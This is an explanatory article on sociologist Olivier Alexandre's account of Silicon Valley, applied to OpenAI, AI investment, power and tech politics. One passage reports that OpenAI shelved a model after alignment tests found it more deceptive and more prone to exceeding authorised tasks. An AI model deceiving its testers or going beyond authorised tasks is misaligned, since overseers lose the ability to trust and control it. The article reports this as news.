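# Olivier Alexandre on generative AI, OpenAI and the AI industry since ChatGPT

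## Who is Olivier Alexandre, and what are his views of the technology industry based on?

Olivier Alexandre is a French sociologist who studies Silicon Valley. He is a researcher at the CNRS, France's national centre for scientific research, and deputy director of its Centre Internet et Société, which he helped found. Seuil published his book *La Tech. Quand la Silicon Valley refait le monde* in March 2023, and University of California Press published an English edition, *Tech: When Silicon Valley Remakes the World*, in 2025. "La tech" is the everyday French name for the digital technology industry and the people who work in it.

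OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco that began in 2015 as a non-profit, released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few months before the French edition appeared. ChatGPT answers typed requests in fluent prose, and made generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) familiar far outside the industry. Interviewers have since asked Alexandre about OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and the race among AI companies. His answers are short and scattered, and draw on research he designed for another purpose.

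### From French cinema to Silicon Valley

Alexandre trained as a sociologist of culture. His lecture slides, *L'industrie du code* (Alexandre, 2020), describe how he studied the French film industry between 2008 and 2012 through archives, more than 200 interviews, and observation on shoots, in editing rooms and at the Cannes festival. His resulting book, *La règle de l'exception* (2015), dealt with the director as *auteur*, the person whom French law and criticism place at the centre of a film. *Grandeur et misère des cinéastes français* (Jouvenet, 2015) pointed out that public policy makes it fairly easy to start a career as a director but does little to sustain one, so turnover is high. Alexandre sorted the profession into three circles, from a small core of decision-makers to a large outer ring of people in precarious positions, and he counted the ability to win interest in a few sentences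 among a director's skills. Much of this resembles what he later found among start-ups, though the parallel is an inference from the two studies and he does not base his account of tech on it.

Alexandre went to California to study Netflix, whose arrival in France in 2014 had alarmed the film trade. Fred Turner, a Stanford professor who had written on the region's counterculture, helped him get a postdoctoral place at the university. In University of California Press' *Q&A with Olivier Alexandre, author of "Tech"* (2025), he recalls cycling to the Netflix campus at Los Gatos and finding no fences, walls or security. He could look at the buildings freely, but he needed the public relations team's consent to enter them or to get anyone inside to talk to him. In *Tech*, a short essay for the website Rorotoko in October 2025, Alexandre calls this the "tech transparency paradox". He writes that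 code, companies and people really are open, but only to visitors who have something to bet, sell or buy. He had nothing to offer, and the Netflix study failed.

While he was stuck he looked for a sociology of Silicon Valley as a whole, found none, and set about writing one.

### What the fieldwork covers

Alexandre started by messaging strangers. Fewer than one in ten replied, and only half of the replies led to an interview, he says in CNRS News' *Silicon Valley, a sociologist in the tech kingdom* (2023). In the evenings he went to meet-ups and to pitch competitions, where founders have a few minutes to present a project. He learned that people in Silicon Valley seldom deal with a stranger directly. Someone who wants to meet a stranger goes through a mutual acquaintance, who vouches for them, and then owes that acquaintance something. Newcomers with a company to sell face the same barrier,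 which is one reason he calls his own path typical.

He made more than 2,000 observations and conducted about 150 interviews, and tried to match the mix of people and organisations in the region. His slides for a December 2025 symposium, *On y voit (presque) rien* (Alexandre, 2025), list entrepreneurs, developers, designers, data analysts and investors among the interviewees, along with lawyers, civil servants, artists, activists and journalists. He also attended trade conferences, hackathons, city hall hearings and the Burning Man festival in Nevada, and assembled data on 15,000 companies from sources such as Crunchbase, a database of start-ups and their funding.

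Nearly all of Alexandre's interviews predate ChatGPT, so when he comments on the industry after November 2022 he is applying an earlier study to it. His earlier slides show that he already had 146 interviews by 2020, and *Jobs, Bezos, Musk, and the Rest* (2023), Marc Abélès's review of the French book, dates the study to 2015–2022. Alexandre himself has given different lengths for it. In the 2023 interview he spoke of seven years, two of them on site; in the 2025 Q&A he spoke of ten, with the same counts of observations and interviews. The 2025 slides carry the dates 2015–2025. The ten years probably include the time he spent following the region from France and preparing the English edition. In the Rorotoko essay he says he finished the book in 2025, just before Donald Trump's second election, but that election took place in November 2024.

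AI came up in Alexandre's fieldwork as one more round of automation, and no chapter title in the English edition names it. One product manager told him that an AI would inevitably replace a person who sorts bug reports for a living within five years. Test staff who used to click through websites by hand had already been replaced. Deubel's *Note de lecture : La tech*, a summary of the French book written for teachers, places artificial intelligence in the 2010s, as the last in a series of technological waves that starts with radio in the 1910s.

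This kind of fieldwork is good evidence on careers, on who knows whom, on what people in the industry value and on how they judge one another's projects. It can also correct stereotypes. The average founder in the region is about 45, not a student in a hooded sweatshirt. It provides very little evidence on how an AI model behaves, whether it is safe, or how much better the next one will be. It also provides limited evidence about the inside of large companies. Alexandre lists observations at firms of every size, including the giants, but in *Silicon Valley, un sociologue au royaume de la tech*, the French version of the 2023 interview with CNRS Le Journal, he said he soon saw that he could not open the "double boîte noire" (double black box) of companies and technologies. His lists give types of company rather than names, so they don't show whether he observed OpenAI from the inside.

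### The 90/10 rule and storytelling

He bases most of what he says about AI on two ideas from his fieldwork. One is the 90/10 rule, his shorthand for an industry in which about 90% of projects fail and 10% succeed. He applies it both to start-ups and to projects inside large companies. He uses it to describe the conditions under which everyone works, not as a measured failure rate, but the funding data in his 2025 slides are consistent with it. Between January 2011 and December 2021, they show 9,691 seed investments, the small sums that get a company going, then 4,038 deals at the next stage (series A), 2,284 at series B, 1,281 at series C and 661 at series D. That is about one series D deal for every fifteen seed deals. Some companies raised no further rounds because a larger firm bought them or they no longer needed investors, not because they failed.

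Storytelling means presenting a project as a persuasive story to win money, staff and attention when nobody knows what will work. Its connection with the 90/10 rule is easiest to see with numbers, which are invented here.

Suppose an investor puts $2 million into each of ten start-ups, and nine return nothing. The tenth must return $20 million for the investor to break even, and $60 million for the fund to triple. One founder forecasts a one-in-ten chance of turning the $2 million into $4 million. That is worth $400,000 on average, so the investor turns her down. Another founder has the same odds but describes a company that would return $60 million. That is worth $6 million on average, three times the stake. Neither founder can prove her forecast, since neither has customers yet. The second has a story that makes a very large outcome conceivable, and she needs that story to get the money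 to try.

She needs the story for other people too, and perhaps for herself. A developer who leaves a big technology company to found a start-up gives up a high salary, bonuses and health insurance, and takes on longer hours and poor odds. Alexandre concludes in his book that the move does not meet the criteria of rational choice, in a passage translated in the final part of *Tech*, a multi-part review on the blog Startup-Book. Developers told him that they wanted to keep control of any value their work might create, and that founding a company was not the surest way to get rich but had the greatest potential.

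Alexandre puts less weight on investors' calculations than on control when he explains storytelling. He told CNRS News that in a world where failure is the rule, telling stories gives companies and individuals some command over their situation. They use stories to manage their image and sell themselves, and they also submit to evaluation, because others can compare and reject their stories. He treats storytelling as a convention with rules. His 2025 slides reproduce Romain Serman's 2016 guide to local manners, which includes storytelling alongside punctuality and same-day replies to email. Serman writes that a good story ties the speaker's point to something bigger, and he compares it to "a missile with a precise target".

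Investors can still consider a founder worth funding after the story the founder told them has failed. One of Alexandre's interviewees had left a doctorate at MIT to start a company with friends, on two or three million dollars of investors' money. The founders fell out within months. One went to Google, another went back to university, and some of them started again. The investors gave them another two or three million, saying, in the translation given in *Tech* (2023), the first instalment of the blog review, "you burned everything, but here is the money".

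*An Ethnography of the Pitch*, a University of Chicago thesis on the start-up programme Y Combinator, offers some independent support for this picture. It treats the pitch as a tool investors use to speculate on a company's future value. The thesis goes further than Alexandre on one point, finding that the pitch involves ethical assumptions about how people should use time and capital as well as a calculation of risk.

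A founder's story may still be true, but Alexandre advises against taking it at face value, which he says he had to learn himself.

### Four errors, and why he gives no verdicts

In the 2025 Q&A, he names four traps for anyone who studies the industry. One is the mayfly syndrome, the habit of chasing whichever entrepreneur or service is attracting attention at the moment. Yahoo was a giant when he began his research, but by the time he finished, it was a joke among technology workers. A study built around the company would have lost most of its relevance. Someone who follows AI from one model launch to the next runs the same risk.

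The entrepreneurial myth is the belief that founders are heroes with inborn gifts of intelligence, foresight or moral force. Alexandre thinks that despising them is no better than idolising them. Both treat the founder's character as the explanation, so nobody asks where the money and influence came from or why the public considers these people so important. In the Rorotoko essay, he sums up his alternative as "The star is the system."

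Alexandre uses "techno-moralism" to mean viewing technology in terms of right and wrong, whether the verdict is enthusiastic or hostile. The "Disneyland effect" occurs when a place has so many attractions (demonstrations, parties, daily announcements, feuds, court cases) that a visitor goes home entertained but has learned nothing he could explain to anyone else. Alexandre says a person can be a visitor, an employee, the designer or the owner of a theme park, but he chose to be an observer.

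He refuses to say whether founders are right mostly because of the warning about techno-moralism. In his experience, values are too personal and too deeply rooted in people's lives for argument to shift them. "I can't say to people what they should think or believe," he says. But he can explain the industry's values to people outside it and point out where its members claim one thing and do another. A verdict on Sam Altman or Elon Musk would also put the individual back at the centre of the account, as the entrepreneurial myth does, though he does not state this reason explicitly. His approach in Le Monde's *Pour la Silicon Valley, «Trump est vu comme une opportunité»* (2025) is typical. Asked why some technology leaders had rallied to Trump, he talked about interest rates, the cost of AI and the Biden administration's plans for taxes and regulation, and neither blamed nor excused the leaders.

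He is less reserved about the industry as a whole. In the 2023 interview he said that Silicon Valley presents itself as a meritocracy but works like an aristocracy, and he ends the book by calling for control over venture capital, the investment in young companies that keeps the 90/10 system going. That demand seems to require some view of right and wrong. He seems to apply his rule less strictly to institutions than to people.

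### How readers received the book

Alexandre's book was mostly well received, in some cases by people who knew him. Turner, who had helped bring him to Stanford, recommended the book as the work of an outsider who had stayed long enough to learn the system. The Startup-Book reviewer, who had debated with Alexandre on French radio, ranked it among the best books on the region and disputed only details, such as the size of the stake in Google that two venture capital firms bought in 1999.

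Abélès is the more useful reader because he has real objections. He admired the chapters on developers, which show stressed workers who mostly muddle through, and he thought that being a foreigner had protected Alexandre from the usual fascination with Silicon Valley. But he wanted a comparison with other technology regions, because without one it is difficult to say what is peculiar to Silicon Valley. He also wanted a closer look at the belief that new technologies, including AI, will lead humanity to a better life, and this gap is awkward now that journalists consult Alexandre about AI.

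Abélès's last objection is to the method. Alexandre calls the people of Silicon Valley "players", a word they use for themselves, by which he means people who want to put the existing order of the world into play. Abélès thinks this confines the study to the categories that local developers and investors use, which makes the description vivid but leaves the study's closing appeal for political control with too little support.

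## Does he see OpenAI and the AI race as something new or as more of the same?

Alexandre's most direct statement about OpenAI concerns its founding. "OpenAI naît sur un malentendu" (OpenAI began with a misunderstanding), he told the French public radio station France Culture for its series "Sam Altman, le messie de l'IA". In his account, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, was very worried about AI and so sought out Altman. Baralon (2026) quoted the remark in *Sam Altman, le gourou de l’IA au bord du précipice*, published in the Swiss newspaper Blick on 26 September 2026.

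The misunderstanding Alexandre mentions was probably about what OpenAI was for, though he may have meant something else. Baralon describes the organisation of 2015 as a non-profit foundation meant to fight Google's dominance in AI, and Alternatives économiques' *OpenAI, si puissant, si fragile* (2026) describes its mission as offering a moral alternative to Google. Someone frightened of AI could support that, and so could someone who wanted to build it before Google did. Musk's later lawsuit involves a similar ambiguity, since he accuses Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the charitable purpose he gave money for.

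### Who approached whom in 2015

The lawsuit made the founders' emails public, and they support only part of Alexandre's version. Andrew Marantz, who co-wrote a New Yorker investigation of Altman, says in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that Altman emailed Musk "out of the blue". In that email, from May 2015, Altman wrote that he saw almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up programme he then ran, should launch a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Musk replied that the idea was probably worth a conversation.

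So Altman approached Musk, at least in writing. The email can't show whether they had already discussed AI in person, or who raised it first, but "out of the blue" does not suggest that Musk had been pursuing him. Alexandre's account of the motive is better supported, because Musk was already warning publicly about AI and Altman's email addressed that fear.

The corrected order fits Alexandre's sociology better than his own version does. In it, an entrepreneur with no product writes to a very rich man and offers him a story about something much larger than a company. Marantz says that Altman made comparisons with the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, throughout his case for founding OpenAI. This is much like the storytelling Alexandre describes, although he does not apply the idea to these emails.

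Altman also came out of the system Alexandre studied. Baralon recounts that he spent two years at Stanford, started a company called Loopt at 19, got a place in Paul Graham's incubator, sold Loopt in 2012 and succeeded Graham two years later. Graham wrote in 2008 that if Altman were dropped on an island of cannibals, he would be king within five years. Baralon calls all this "le storytelling du génie", the storytelling of genius. A less admiring account would be that, by the time he wrote to Musk, Altman had spent ten years meeting investors and judging other people's pitches.

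The case went to trial in Oakland in 2026. Wachspress went to the courthouse on the fifth day and found more cameras than protesters outside (*More and more, and everyone loses*, 2026). A contest between two famous men over who betrayed whom is a good example of Alexandre's Disneyland effect. The emails are still useful because they show how a founder raised support when he had nothing to sell.

### The case for continuity

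The argument below, that AI is a continuation of what came before, is a reading of Alexandre's work. He does not make it in his interviews with CNRS News, Le Monde or his American publisher. He may have put the matter more directly elsewhere, since his author page at AOC, a French online journal, lists pieces from July 2024 and May 2025.

The best evidence is an interview with University of California Press in September 2025, nearly three years after the release of ChatGPT, in which he compared Silicon Valley to a theme park. Some attractions had changed, he said, but "the structure of the park, its core-organization, are still the same". As he described that organisation later in the interview, companies produce services, entrepreneurs lead the companies, venture capitalists fund the entrepreneurs with money from around the world, and the services disrupt ever larger and more distant markets.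 When people complain that their lives have not improved as promised, technologists design philanthropic programmes for them. OpenAI and its rivals fit most of this description.

Technological waves come and go within that structure. In Deubel's summary of the book, they include transistors, microprocessors, personal computers, the internet, mobile phones and, most recently, AI. The wording of the list is Deubel's and may not be Alexandre's. The dates are also rough, since Deubel puts transistors in the 1930s and Bell Labs built the first one in 1947. On Deubel's chronology, ChatGPT made an existing wave visible to the public, and OpenAI was one of the companies that formed during it.

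The book also describes how a company grows, in a passage the Startup-Book review *Tech* translates at length. At first, a few enthusiasts tinker, and nobody yet knows what the product is for. Alexandre's examples include the Homebrew Computer Club of the 1970s and the student dormitory where Facebook began. Once there is a stable product, the company needs skilled engineers and much more money. Later it has a known market, its procedures become rigid, and it starts buying other companies to stay inventive. Google bought 236 companies in twenty years.

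OpenAI's history follows this path for a while. It was founded as the moral alternative to Google and began as a research group with no product. Then ChatGPT became a sudden hit, reaching 100 million users in two months, according to Alternatives économiques. By early 2026 OpenAI had adopted a good part of Google's business plan. It had announced that ChatGPT would carry advertising, which is the main source of income for Google and Facebook, and it was trying to become the one intermediary between users and every other digital service.

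Rivals have also multiplied in a familiar way. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. *« Il ne veut pas me laisser trop de pouvoir »* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026) reports Altman's explanation that several founders start AI companies because they fear that one person will hold too much power, and that this may be true of Musk. Altman is hardly a neutral witness to his competitors' motives, but Alexandre's developers gave a related reason for leaving large companies. They wanted to keep control of any value their work created. The AI founders claim a grander version of this motive, which is to control the technology itself.

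### Old beliefs about the far future

The ideas around AI are also older than ChatGPT. In October 2023 Alexandre told CNRS News that libertarianism, transhumanism, the technological singularity and longtermism were among the currents of thought that influenced Silicon Valley. Transhumanism holds that technology can and should fundamentally improve the human condition. The singularity is a predicted moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and progress speeds up beyond human control or understanding. Longtermism prioritizes protecting humanity's potential over the very long run. Alexandre said these ideas spread through online publications and groups that bring together people from business, universities and foundations.

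His book maps the currents with a figure from 2013, nine years before ChatGPT. The back cover of the French edition, which Deubel reproduces, says Silicon Valley scientists are working to surpass the human through the machine. The French review La Vie des idées (2025) cites two earlier books by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, from 1990 and 1999. It finds the same "mythology" in the March 2023 open letter that Musk and others signed after ChatGPT came out, which warned that digital minds could threaten humanity's future. It adds that the philosopher Gilbert Simondon was criticising this way of imagining technology in the 1960s.

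This evidence shows that the ideas were available when the AI companies formed, but not how many people held them or whether they drove any decision. According to the Startup-Book review, Alexandre himself doubts that the ideas are very new or coherent. He also notes that in the early 2010s the Libertarian Party had about 2,600 of San Francisco's 468,000 registered voters. The age of Kurzweil's predictions is no evidence that they are wrong.

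Alexandre's account of longtermism leaves out the concern most relevant here, which is preventing human extinction. He told CNRS News that longtermism looks hundreds of years ahead, mainly at technological progress, and asks how to save and optimise future innovations. Longtermists usually think in far longer spans, and many of them put preventing extinction first, with AI among the main dangers. His description makes it hard to see why some of them want AI development to slow down.

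### What very large investments change

One remark suggests that he also sees AI as a shock to the whole industry, which is more than a change of fashion. In March 2025 he told Le Monde that technology companies were going through a period of turbulence. Interest rates had risen, and "l'IA nécessite de très gros investissements et bouscule l'industrie" (AI needs very large investments and is shaking up the industry). He also mentioned Chinese competition and the threat of regulation. However, he said this in passing, while explaining why some executives had turned to Trump, and was not analysing AI itself.

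The two pressures he named make each other worse. Higher interest rates make a distant success worth less today. In an invented example, $60 million due in ten years is worth about $49 million now at an interest rate of 2%, but about $37 million at 5%. Investors therefore had reason to become more cautious just as AI companies began asking them for much larger sums.

By March 2026, Alternatives économiques reports, OpenAI had committed to more than $1,000 billion of investment on annual revenue of $20 billion. That is fifty years of revenue at the same rate, and the company was losing tens of billions a year. Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, in a securities filing that Fortune covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026).

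The organisation Alexandre describes can survive this. Founders still tell a story about an enormous future market, backers still pay before anyone knows whether the story is true, and engineers still join in the hope of a share. But being wrong now costs much more. A venture capitalist can afford to lose nine stakes of $2 million, whereas nobody can make ten investments of a trillion dollars each. The 90/10 rule only works if investors can absorb the failures, and the failure of one of the biggest AI companies would now be too large for that.

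The backers are also different. Microsoft holds 27% of OpenAI, whose other main partners include Amazon, Nvidia, AMD, Oracle and SoftBank. Several of them sell OpenAI chips and data centres, so they would lose a customer as well as an investment if it failed. According to Alternatives économiques, OpenAI's growth is hard to sustain technically, economically and in its energy use, but a collapse is unlikely in the short term because so many partners are involved. OpenAI's position differs from that of the founders Alexandre interviewed, for whom failure was an everyday event.

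OpenAI is hard to place among his phases of growth for the same reason. The introduction to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* calls the company a start-up because there is no real data about its business, but groups the interview with those of public companies because OpenAI is so important. OpenAI faces the uncertainty of a young company but spends amounts that normally only a mature one could finance.

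Alexandre's theory can accommodate a shift from clever programmers to chips and capital, perhaps too easily. In his Rorotoko essay *Tech* he writes that the system is what counts "whatever the key compound is: data, people, infrastructure, capital", so the shift would be a new ingredient in the same system. But if the system stays the same whatever it runs on, it is difficult to say what would count as a real change. One reasonable test is whether newcomers can still get in by persuading strangers to fund them. If a few established companies end up paying for everything and choosing who competes, the organisation he studied will have gone, even if the pitch competitions continue. Anthropic got in as late as 2021, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has tried to match its rivals with much less computing power, so the industry was still open to newcomers then.

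On this evidence, Alexandre seems to see the AI companies as the latest part of a structure he already knew, but one that AI has made far more expensive to run. He has not said whether the expense will eventually break it.

### What he says about danger from AI

Alexandre has said very little about whether AI itself is dangerous. On France Culture he cited Musk's worry as a motive, which doesn't show whether Alexandre shares it. In the interviews with CNRS News, Le Monde and University of California Press, he doesn't estimate the risk that AI systems escape human control or cause a catastrophe.

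In the 2025 interview with his publisher, Alexandre lists bubbles, Chinese competition and regulation among the industry's problems. He considers it a bigger problem that Silicon Valley's solutions have become everyone's problems, such as fake news, too much information and devices that are soon obsolete, while shortages of food, energy and water go unaddressed. These harms come from products that work roughly as intended and from priorities he thinks are wrong. He doesn't list the different kind of problem that would arise if a system deceived its developers or exceeded its instructions.

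He came close to the subject when he told Le Monde about a Californian proposal to regulate AI, which he said had caused controversy and then been withdrawn. He probably meant SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from the most powerful models, which Governor Gavin Newsom in fact vetoed in September 2024. Alexandre mentioned it as one of several grievances between the industry and the Democrats, and did not discuss whether the bill's supporters were right about the danger.

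This silence is consistent with the limits of his fieldwork and is not disbelief. But because beliefs about AI appear in his work only as part of the local culture, next to Burning Man, readers could easily conclude that these beliefs are unfounded just because people there have long held them.

### Two decisions of autumn 2026

Competition and storytelling explain a good deal about how AI companies raise money. They may or may not also explain how the companies handle danger, and two recent decisions allow a rough test of this, though Alexandre does not propose it himself. If rivalry alone determined what companies did, they would release each model as soon as they could sell it and sacrifice almost nothing for the safety they talk about.

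On 15 September 2026, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* reported Altman as saying that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. Two weeks later, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

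Pure rivalry does not predict that, but a more careful version of the same explanation fits better. Baralon describes a general panic that autumn over security failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, and she asks whether Altman's new caution came from conviction or from a businessman's gift for adapting. A company under suspicion has a commercial reason to be seen holding something back, and customers have little use for a model that deceives them. The sacrifice was also limited, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

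Anthropic's decision is harder to interpret. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A student of storytelling would expect something close to this, an essay that announces restraint but has little effect on the race. A company that sincerely wanted more time but was afraid of losing its place might also do the same.

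Storytelling can explain the timing and tone of such announcements. Whether GPT-6.1 Astra deceived its testers more often than earlier models did is a separate question, for people who can examine the model. A longer delay would be better evidence of a company's motives, especially if the company kept it up while rivals went ahead and took its customers.

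## Who holds power over AI, in his account, and what does he object to?

A handful of executives made the two decisions of autumn 2026. Alexandre has not counted the people who control AI, but he told CNRS News in 2023 that about 3,000 people hold the leading positions in Silicon Valley as a whole: heads of large companies, their key executives and managers, the main investors and star engineers. The region also has some 35,000 people running companies, and three million who work in tech directly or indirectly.

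The region has around 15,000 companies. In the French version of the interview, in CNRS Le Journal, Alexandre says most have fewer than ten employees, but the English translation changes "most" to "half". He calls Google, Netflix and Amazon the trees that hide the forest.

These numbers are rough. Alexandre also says the region has nine million inhabitants and covers 200 square kilometres, which would make it more than twice as densely populated as Paris, so the two figures must be for different territories. He doesn't explain in the interview how he arrived at 3,000.

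### A meritocracy that works like an aristocracy

Alexandre calls Silicon Valley an aristocracy built around Stanford and the few thousand people who monopolise the leading roles. He is not describing inherited rank. Half the region's people come from other countries, and many founders did not attend famous universities. Deubel notes that entrepreneurs there can make a fortune in a few years without coming from a long family line.

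The charge makes more sense as a claim about who rises to the top. Young graduates of leading American universities are a very small minority in the region, but Alexandre says they are typical of the companies that go public. This is partly because people there meet strangers only through someone who will vouch for them. A Stanford graduate probably knows such a person already, while a newcomer with an equally good project has to find one first.

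Another possible explanation is that Stanford admits unusually able people who would have succeeded anyway. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare similar founders with and without the connections, which interviews can't do.

The income gap is wide. Deubel, citing the book, reports that the median income of the richest tenth of households rose by 87% between 2010 and 2020, while a third of the region's households lived below the poverty line. That line is presumably adjusted for local prices, since the official poverty rate there is much lower.

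### OpenAI in Nairobi

Some of the burden falls on people much further away. Alexandre describes Silicon Valley as a place where people decide and design, while people elsewhere do the manufacturing and much of the routine work. He said Nairobi, for example, had become an important outsourcing centre for several companies, including OpenAI. He called the whole arrangement "unequal exchange". It also includes rare-earth mining, components from Chinese subcontractors, and content moderation in countries with weaker social and environmental standards.

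Alexandre didn't say what the workers in Nairobi did for OpenAI or what they earned. Hao's *Empire of AI*, a book about the company, draws on the experience of Kenyan data workers and on water activists in Chile. Data workers read, sort and label examples, which developers use to train a model or to filter out its worst answers. The activists' complaint is closer to Alexandre's remark that supposedly "immaterial" services depend on a polluting industry.

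Alexandre presents Nairobi as part of a contradiction, in which an industry that claims to serve everyone's interests leaves its worst jobs to people with little protection. His objection would apply even if those jobs were better than the local alternatives. Defenders of outsourcing usually argue that a wage that looks poor in California may be a good one in Kenya. We can't test that argument with Alexandre's brief example, because he gives no wages and did his fieldwork in California.

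### "A monopoly on our futures"

Alexandre objects mainly to Silicon Valley's entrepreneurs deciding what the future will be like. In the September 2025 interview with University of California Press, he asked which alternative worlds the Silicon Valley model prevents us from exploring. He mentioned Altman seeking trillions of dollars for his company, and Musk saying that Mars should be our absolute priority, and asked how far their ambitions "reduce the scope of our future". He said that treating Silicon Valley as the only model to follow gives its entrepreneurs "a monopoly on our futures".

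He doesn't spell out how one person's ambition narrows everyone else's choices. It could happen through scarcity, since engineers, electricity and money used for AI can't be used to address the shortages of food, energy and water that he thinks the industry neglects. It could also happen through dependence, since once schools, companies and governments have organised their work around a product, going back is hard, even for people who never wanted the product.

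Both mechanisms make the argument apply more strongly to Altman than to Musk's plans for Mars. A small settlement on Mars would change little for most people on Earth, while trillions of dollars of AI investment would affect electricity supplies, jobs and schools in places whose inhabitants had no say.

Alexandre's concern about power can hold even without a monopoly. Altman and Musk are rivals, Chinese companies compete with both, and customers can refuse to buy, but the competitors can all be heading in the same direction. Someone who wants AI to develop more slowly, or to serve quite different purposes, can't get that by switching chatbots. Alexandre also puts some responsibility on the public by saying that "we agree" to give entrepreneurs this power, which would mean that we could also withdraw our agreement.

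### Can he ask for democracy and stay neutral?

Alexandre says that, as a sociologist, he is not there to say whether Altman and Musk are right or wrong. Moments later, he ends his argument by saying that the future is political and asking whether we should want a democratic way to choose it. Few readers will take that question as open, and "monopoly" is hardly a neutral word, so he seems to be slipping into the techno-moralism he warns against.

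The best reply on his behalf is that he is asking who should choose the goals, not which goals are good. A person can want to see humans on Mars and still object to one businessman setting that priority for everyone. His refusal to judge between values could also be a reason to ask who chooses. If a sociologist can't show that one set of values is correct, people who disagree need a fair way to live with the disagreement, and voting is the most familiar one.

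This works only up to a point, because a preference for democratic choice is itself a value, and some of the people he studied don't share it. Libertarians want to extend the market to most of social life, and see the state as a threat when it limits individual freedom. Alexandre told Le Monde that people in Silicon Valley are naturally drawn to the idea that the company is the basic political unit, and that states, unions and small shareholders should have as little influence over it as possible. Someone who believes this will answer that the public already chooses the future by buying some products and ignoring others. To reply, Alexandre would have to argue about right and wrong. His complaint that the industry neglects food and water is also about goals. It would be simpler to say that he speaks as a citizen in these passages, which he is entitled to do.

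Alexandre is vague about what a democratic choice would involve. In the book, as Abélès notes, he appeals to "political and business leaders", who are an odd audience for a democratic demand. After reading it, Abélès expected the industry to resist state control for a long time. Alexandre's most definite proposal is to supervise venture capital. This would miss much of the money in AI, since several of OpenAI's largest backers are established technology companies.

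### Why some technology leaders backed Trump

Alexandre discussed political power in most detail in the Le Monde interview of 25 March 2025. He divided Trump's supporters in the industry into an inner circle (Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks), self-described patriots such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and opportunists such as Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon.

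He thought the industry's turbulence, including higher interest rates, the cost of AI, Chinese competition and the threat of regulation, had played a decisive part. *De la résistance des travailleurs de la tech contre l’oligarchie* (Guillaud, 2026) presents a similar explanation from JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine's book *Against Tech Oligarchy*, in which the industry's slump after the pandemic pushed billionaires towards Trump.

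The Democrats had also given people in tech grievances. President Biden had put Lina Khan, a critic of the large technology companies, in charge of the competition authority, and had begun to regulate AI. Investors also felt threatened by plans for social and environmental standards for venture capital, a strict framework for cryptocurrencies, and a tax on unrealised gains. Under such a tax, a founder whose shares rose by $100 million could owe money before selling any. Some grievances were personal. Biden did not invite Tesla to a 2021 summit on electric cars, and a Californian Democrat had crudely told Musk to get lost. Alexandre concluded that many of Trump's backers in tech supported him less from conviction than to stop Kamala Harris from winning.

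Standards for venture capital are close to what Alexandre calls for at the end of his book, though he does not mention this in the interview. If a fairly mild version of such standards helped drive investors into Trump's camp, his own proposal would meet fierce opposition, much as Abélès expected.

The Californian AI bill on his list, probably SB 1047, fits his argument less well. It would have made developers of the most expensive models write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them. Governor Newsom, a leading Democrat, vetoed the bill (Alexandre said it was withdrawn), which gave its opponents in the industry what they wanted. Musk had publicly supported the bill, so it can't explain why he turned against the Democrats.

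### A minority with a lot of money

Alexandre denied that Silicon Valley as a whole had moved to the right. He said that even among tech billionaires, more supported Harris than Trump. Trump's share of the vote in San Francisco rose from 9% in 2016 to 16% in 2024, but by Alexandre's figures his share did not exceed 25% in the three counties of Silicon Valley. Employees of Netflix, Google and Apple still donated overwhelmingly to Democrats.

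This is good evidence against a mass conversion, although a rise from 9% to 16% is steep. It is much weaker evidence about power. If a few thousand people dominate the industry, as Alexandre says, the votes of everyone else in the region are a poor guide to what the industry will do. His own donation figures support this point. Bill Gates reportedly gave $50 million to Harris, while Musk spent more than $250 million on the other side and had a social network, X, to spread his views.

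### How long did the alliance last?

Alexandre doubted that the alliance would hold for long. He saw a conflict between the industry, which depends on immigrants, and workers hurt by factory closures, who wanted closed borders. A first clash came in late 2024, when Trump chose Sriram Krishnan, an Indian-born engineer, as an AI adviser. Alexandre thought that Vice-President J. D. Vance, who came from Ohio's middle class and had the support of Silicon Valley investors, would be crucial to holding the two sides together.

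Musk and Trump fell out in public less than three months after the interview, which seemed to prove Alexandre right. But the wider alliance survived, and on 8 October 2026 Trump gave Musk a medal. In April 2026, Public Citizen's *Big Tech Embraces Trump* (2026) still described deliberate campaigns by technology companies to win the administration's favour. About five weeks before the November 2026 midterms, Altman, Zuckerberg and others went to the White House to support Trump's "Super Intelligence" agenda, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Says Tech Leaders Misread Politics by Backing Trump* (2026).

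Then the Republicans lost both houses of Congress. 김 (2026), in *트럼프와 밀착했던 美 빅테크 '역풍'⋯공화당도 '거리두기'*, relays a Financial Times report that large technology companies had given Republican campaign groups more than $600 million. Some Republicans blamed the defeat on these ties, and one strategist wanted to send the tech magnates back to Silicon Valley. The companies quickly adjusted, with OpenAI hiring Jessica Schumer, whose father leads the Democrats in the Senate, and Meta and Palantir looking for lobbyists with Democratic connections. Zimmermann (2026), in *How tech leaders have responded to the midterm elections*, reports that by the end of the month Musk was among the executives who had tempered their support for Trump.

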